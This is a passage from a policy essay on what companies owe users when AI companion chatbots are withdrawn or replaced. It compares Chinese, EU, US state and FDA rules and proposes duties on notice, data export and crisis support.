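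The measures also forbid providers from flattering users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers can't aim to replace social contact with the service, and they can't obstruct a user who wants to leave the conversation. 法治日报's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), a legal commentary, describes this as a shift from regulating content to regulating relationships, because individually acceptable messages can add up to emotional manipulation.

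These protections against dependence helped cause a sudden loss. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told the Chinese business news site 每经网 (2026) that companies withdrew their characters mainly because of the cost and uncertainty of complying. He also said that people disagree about what counts as emotional interaction. The government published the final measures 96 days before they took effect, so the companies had about eight times as much warning as Doubao gave its users. Lawmakers could have required companies to give users more of that warning.

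The penalties are weak as well. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning and order corrections. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service, which has little effect on a company that has already closed, and fine it up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The maximum fine doubles if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm.

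### European rules on changes and data

The European Union's rules on changes to digital services apply whether or not a chatbot counts as a companion. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 covers services that consumers receive over a period of time, whether they pay money or, in most cases, provide personal data instead. A provider may change the service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. The provider must also inform the user clearly and make the change at no extra cost to her.

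If a change harms a user's use of the service in more than a minor way, the provider must tell the user reasonably in advance, and the user can cancel free of charge within 30 days. The right to cancel doesn't apply if the provider lets the user keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to keep old models available.

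Suppose a subscriber in Berlin loses a warm model and gets a colder one that makes fewer mistakes. To cancel under Article 19, she would have to show that the change harmed her in more than a minor way. The directive's preamble calls for an objective test based on the service's purpose and the features normal for its type, so a court might give little weight to her attachment to the old model. If she won, she could leave her subscription but couldn't get that model back. The right to cancel helps even less if the user is on a free plan. Article 19 also deals with changes to a service, and the rules for closing one come mostly from the contract and national law.

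Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people obtain a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided, and have it sent directly to another service where technically feasible. This right applies when the company processes the data by automated means, under a contract or with the person's consent. The right should cover the messages a user wrote. European regulators' guidance excludes conclusions a company draws from the data, so the model's notes about the user may not be included. A consumer who cancels can also retrieve other content she created, such as a character description, with some exceptions.

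### American companion laws are about other dangers

California and New York passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and, at least in some circumstances, to tell users that they are talking to an AI. California's law adds protections for minors and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Neither law, as enacted, requires notice before an operator withdraws a companion or replaces its model. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* likewise describes American state chatbot laws as covering disclosure and user safety.

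辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the two states' laws with China's draft. She argues that the American approach leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm, while China's treats users as vulnerable. A person who is grieving for an AI companion but isn't in danger gets little from the American laws and has to rely on their contract and on general consumer law, which is most useful if the company has broken a specific promise.

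### How regulators treat a new model in a medical device

Replacing a model version is a much more formal process when the software is a medical device. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared an app that treats depression, for example, the manufacturer generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect the app's safety or effectiveness. Replacing the language model that patients talk to would probably be such a change.

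Since 2022, American law has also allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. In its guidance, the FDA also asks how the manufacturer will inform users of an update.

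For example, the plan might require a new model to recognize at least 95 percent of crisis messages and to do no worse than the old one for any age group. A model that recognized 97 percent overall but did worse than the old one with teenagers would fail. OpenAI had not published limits of this kind when it released GPT-5.1.

Medical device rules cover whether the new version is safe and works, and mostly not a patient's attachment to the old one. They generally don't require a manufacturer to keep selling a product. Whether they apply depends on the product's intended use, so an app marketed for companionship usually falls outside them even if people use it as therapy.

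| Law | If the service ends | If the model changes | Copies of the user's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | Advance notice, with no minimum period | Safety assessment if the change is significant | Users can copy and delete chats |
| EU consumer and data law | Mostly left to the contract and national law | Clear notice, and a right to cancel if the harm is more than minor | Export of personal data and some other content |
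| California and New York companion laws | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| FDA device rules | Generally no duty to keep supplying the product | New review, or a plan approved in advance | Not their subject |

### The argument for a clinician's duty

Barnett and Coffman quote a definition of a fiduciary as someone who accepts another person's trust and agrees to act only in that person's interest. The law holds fiduciaries to a high standard because trust gives them the chance to exert undue influence. A companion company has similar power. It invites people to confide in its product, stores what they tell it and can end the relationship on its own. The trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that a model's warmth also creates some of the attachment, so the company is partly responsible for how much the ending hurts.

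The same definition also supports the argument that AI companies don't owe users the duties doctors owe patients. An AI company has not agreed to act only in its users' interest. It usually holds no clinical license, makes no diagnosis and tells people that its product isn't treatment. The AMA says that doctors should not stop care without giving notice and help "when further treatment is medically indicated", but a person can miss GPT-4o badly without having any treatment to continue. If the law called a chatbot treatment, people might trust it more than they should. The cost of complying could also drive companies out of the market, which users in China have already seen happen suddenly.

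This reply is convincing for general assistants, but much less so for an app that advertises emotional support while its terms of service deny any responsibility for it. Courts and regulators should look at what the company encouraged people to do and what it knew about their reliance, for instance from their hours of use. Xue also thinks providers should carry most of the responsibility for preventing harm, through product design as well as checks on content.

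Holding AI companies to a clinician's full duty might disappoint the users who most want it. Therapists have to end relationships that do harm, so a company with the same duty might have to judge a user's private life from her transcripts and take away a companion she wanted to keep. Clinicians may also retire, so even the strictest version of the duty would have given GPT-4o's users a better ending but no right to keep the model.

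### Withdrawal as dispossession

Wu describes a 2026 paper by Luo and Chen that calls the withdrawal of a model a form of "dispossession". They argue that it can disrupt the relationships and habits people have formed with the model, and that existing law and ethics don't adequately address these losses. Some Chinese users made a related complaint about losing their "digital intellectual property", and 凤凰网 reports that consumer complaint sites received nearly a thousand complaints.

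One objection to these duties is that users never owned the model and only had access to it under terms that normally let the company change or withdraw it. Users have the strongest claim to things they made themselves, such as messages and character descriptions, and the weakest claim to the weights, which the company built and many people share.

Wu cites research by Engels, who argues that people who can't export their data become locked in to a platform and lose bargaining power when its prices or services change. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, because recovery depends on other people acknowledging their distress.

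Users can deserve notice before a model is retired even if the retirement doesn't take away their property. Many legal systems require landlords to give tenants notice, though tenants don't own their homes.

### Duties that don't require a medical label

Much of what a departing doctor has to do is administrative and takes no clinical judgment. Lawmakers could apply similar duties to any chatbot or companion app that people use regularly:

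- The company would email everyone who had used the model regularly in the past year, with a fixed minimum notice period and an exception for urgent safety problems.
- It would tell people when they sign up that the model may change or disappear.
- Users could export all their chats, saved memories and characters together, and could still do so for several months after a closure. Keeping intimate conversations for seven or ten years, as doctors keep records, would create too great a privacy risk.
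- If the service changed hands, adults would choose whether their conversations went to the new owner.
- Before a version swap, the company would publish the safety results that the new model had to achieve.
- Subscribers could cancel and get back the unused part of their payment.
- A closing service would show crisis lines in its final notice and keep them on the login page for a while, because some people will return in distress after missing the announcement.
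- Companion companies would set aside money to run the export if they went bankrupt, much as therapists plan for their own death or illness.

Clinicians should remain responsible for assessing a person's mental health and arranging treatment. Providers of apps that sell emotional support could reasonably owe users more than providers of general assistants do, such as a period of overlap and staff who can answer questions about the closure.

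Small companies would find some of these duties hard to afford. China requires a safety assessment when a service launches and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A similar size threshold would be a mistake for notice and exports. Soulmate had only thousands of users, and a law that exempted small companies would have left them with the same week's notice.
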